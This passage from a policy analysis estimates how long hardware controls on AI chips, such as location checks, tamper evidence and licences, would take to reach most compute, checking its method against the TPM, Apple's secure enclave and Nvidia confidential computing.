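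Older chips would fall to half of all compute in about eight months at recent growth, or a little over 13 months if spending went flat. Growth makes a larger difference for 90% coverage, which would take about two years at recent growth and more than four with flat spending.

AI tools may speed up design and testing, and *Can hardware save us from software* lists this as one reason its dates could be too late. The time chips spend in the factory is harder to shorten.

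### Why they could be slower

Government policy can change before a control is fully deployed. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues sketched a path in which US export rules would create demand for secure data centres abroad, the design would mature there, and governments would then require it more widely. The Commerce Department abandoned those export rules the next month. Political events can also help. In November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that spying allegations involving Nvidia were likely to help the chip bills, which had been pending for much of the year. But a control that takes eight years to deploy has to survive at least two presidential elections, any of which could lead to its cancellation.

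Chipmakers not covered by the rule can undo a finished rollout. Petrie and colleagues concede that a state able to produce chips could gradually leave an agreement by making them without the control. Chinese companies already make some AI chips. Ansari worries that the concentration of manufacturing, which makes hardware controls practical, may fade in about the time needed to develop them. If so, a late start would delay full deployment by more than the years lost, because there would be more designers and factories to bring in.

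Then there are repairs. Suppose a flaw that no update can fix becomes public 20 months after the first controlled chips ship, which is how long the median console lasted, and the designer needs a year to ship corrected hardware. At recent growth, corrected chips would need about another eight months to become most of the stock:

20 months + 12 months + about 8 months ≈ 40 months

A control that covered most compute within its first year would drop below half in month 20 and not recover its majority until about month 40. AI chips may resist attack much longer than consoles did, or a state laboratory may break them sooner and keep it secret. The slow estimate for licences allows time for one such break, and a second would push that estimate past 2040.

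### What would these methods have predicted?

The TPM is the harder test of the CNAS and Ansari figures. Adding their 5.5 to 8 years to October 1999, when the alliance formed, gives wide deployment between spring 2005 and autumn 2007. Microsoft didn't require a TPM even on new PCs until July 2016, so the prediction was too early by about nine years or more.

After Microsoft's decision, simple replacement arithmetic works much better. If owners replace a fifth of their PCs each year, then by October 2022 the share bought since the rule should have been:

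1 − 0.8^6.25 ≈ 75%

Lansweeper found a suitable TPM switched on in about 65% of business workstations, and some of the others had one that was switched off. That is a good result for such a crude formula, though some PCs sold before the rule also had the chip.

Four years from the first phone with Apple's enclave, released in September 2013, gives September 2017. Most active devices had an enclave by December 2017 at the latest. Petrie and Aarne's range of 2.7 to 3.9 years gives mid-2016 to mid-2017, which also fits, since the December date is only an upper limit. Apple had decided to include the enclave before the count began, so the forecast covered only the rollout, which is easier to predict than the decision.

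Neither case is a fully fair test of the stage estimates, because both supplied some of the intervals used to make them. Nvidia's confidential computing is a better check on the replacement stage. Three years after the H100 first shipped, generations that support the feature made up about 97% of the Nvidia compute sold since 2022 (61 of Nvidia's 63 percentage points of all compute sold). The formula would have predicted roughly that share, but it doesn't cover whether customers must turn the feature on, which nobody has required.

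### What would change the estimate?

The defence bill should come first, possibly within days. The Commerce Department's report is due by the end of July 2027 under the June deadlines. If the bill's final text and the report require location checks at American companies' foreign data centres too, confidence in the location forecast should rise to about 80%. If the department accepts company certifications everywhere, confidence should fall to about 30%.

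For tamper evidence, the most informative news would be a large chip designer announcing an enclosure with a release date. An announcement before the end of 2027 would make the early end of the range more likely than the late end. A published standard would matter nearly as much, because buyers could then require it in their contracts. If neither has happened by the end of 2028, the condition will have failed, and the whole range should shift a year later for each further year without one.

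Licences need a different kind of evidence because so little is known about how well they would resist tampering by a chip's owner. CNAS proposed a public prize for finding flaws in the security hardware of current AI chips. If skilled outsiders had a protected chip for a year and failed to break it, the extra year for corrections could be removed from the slow case. If they broke it in a week with cheap equipment, five years of development would look optimistic. A serious AI incident could quickly change the political odds, but the chips would still take years to design and make.
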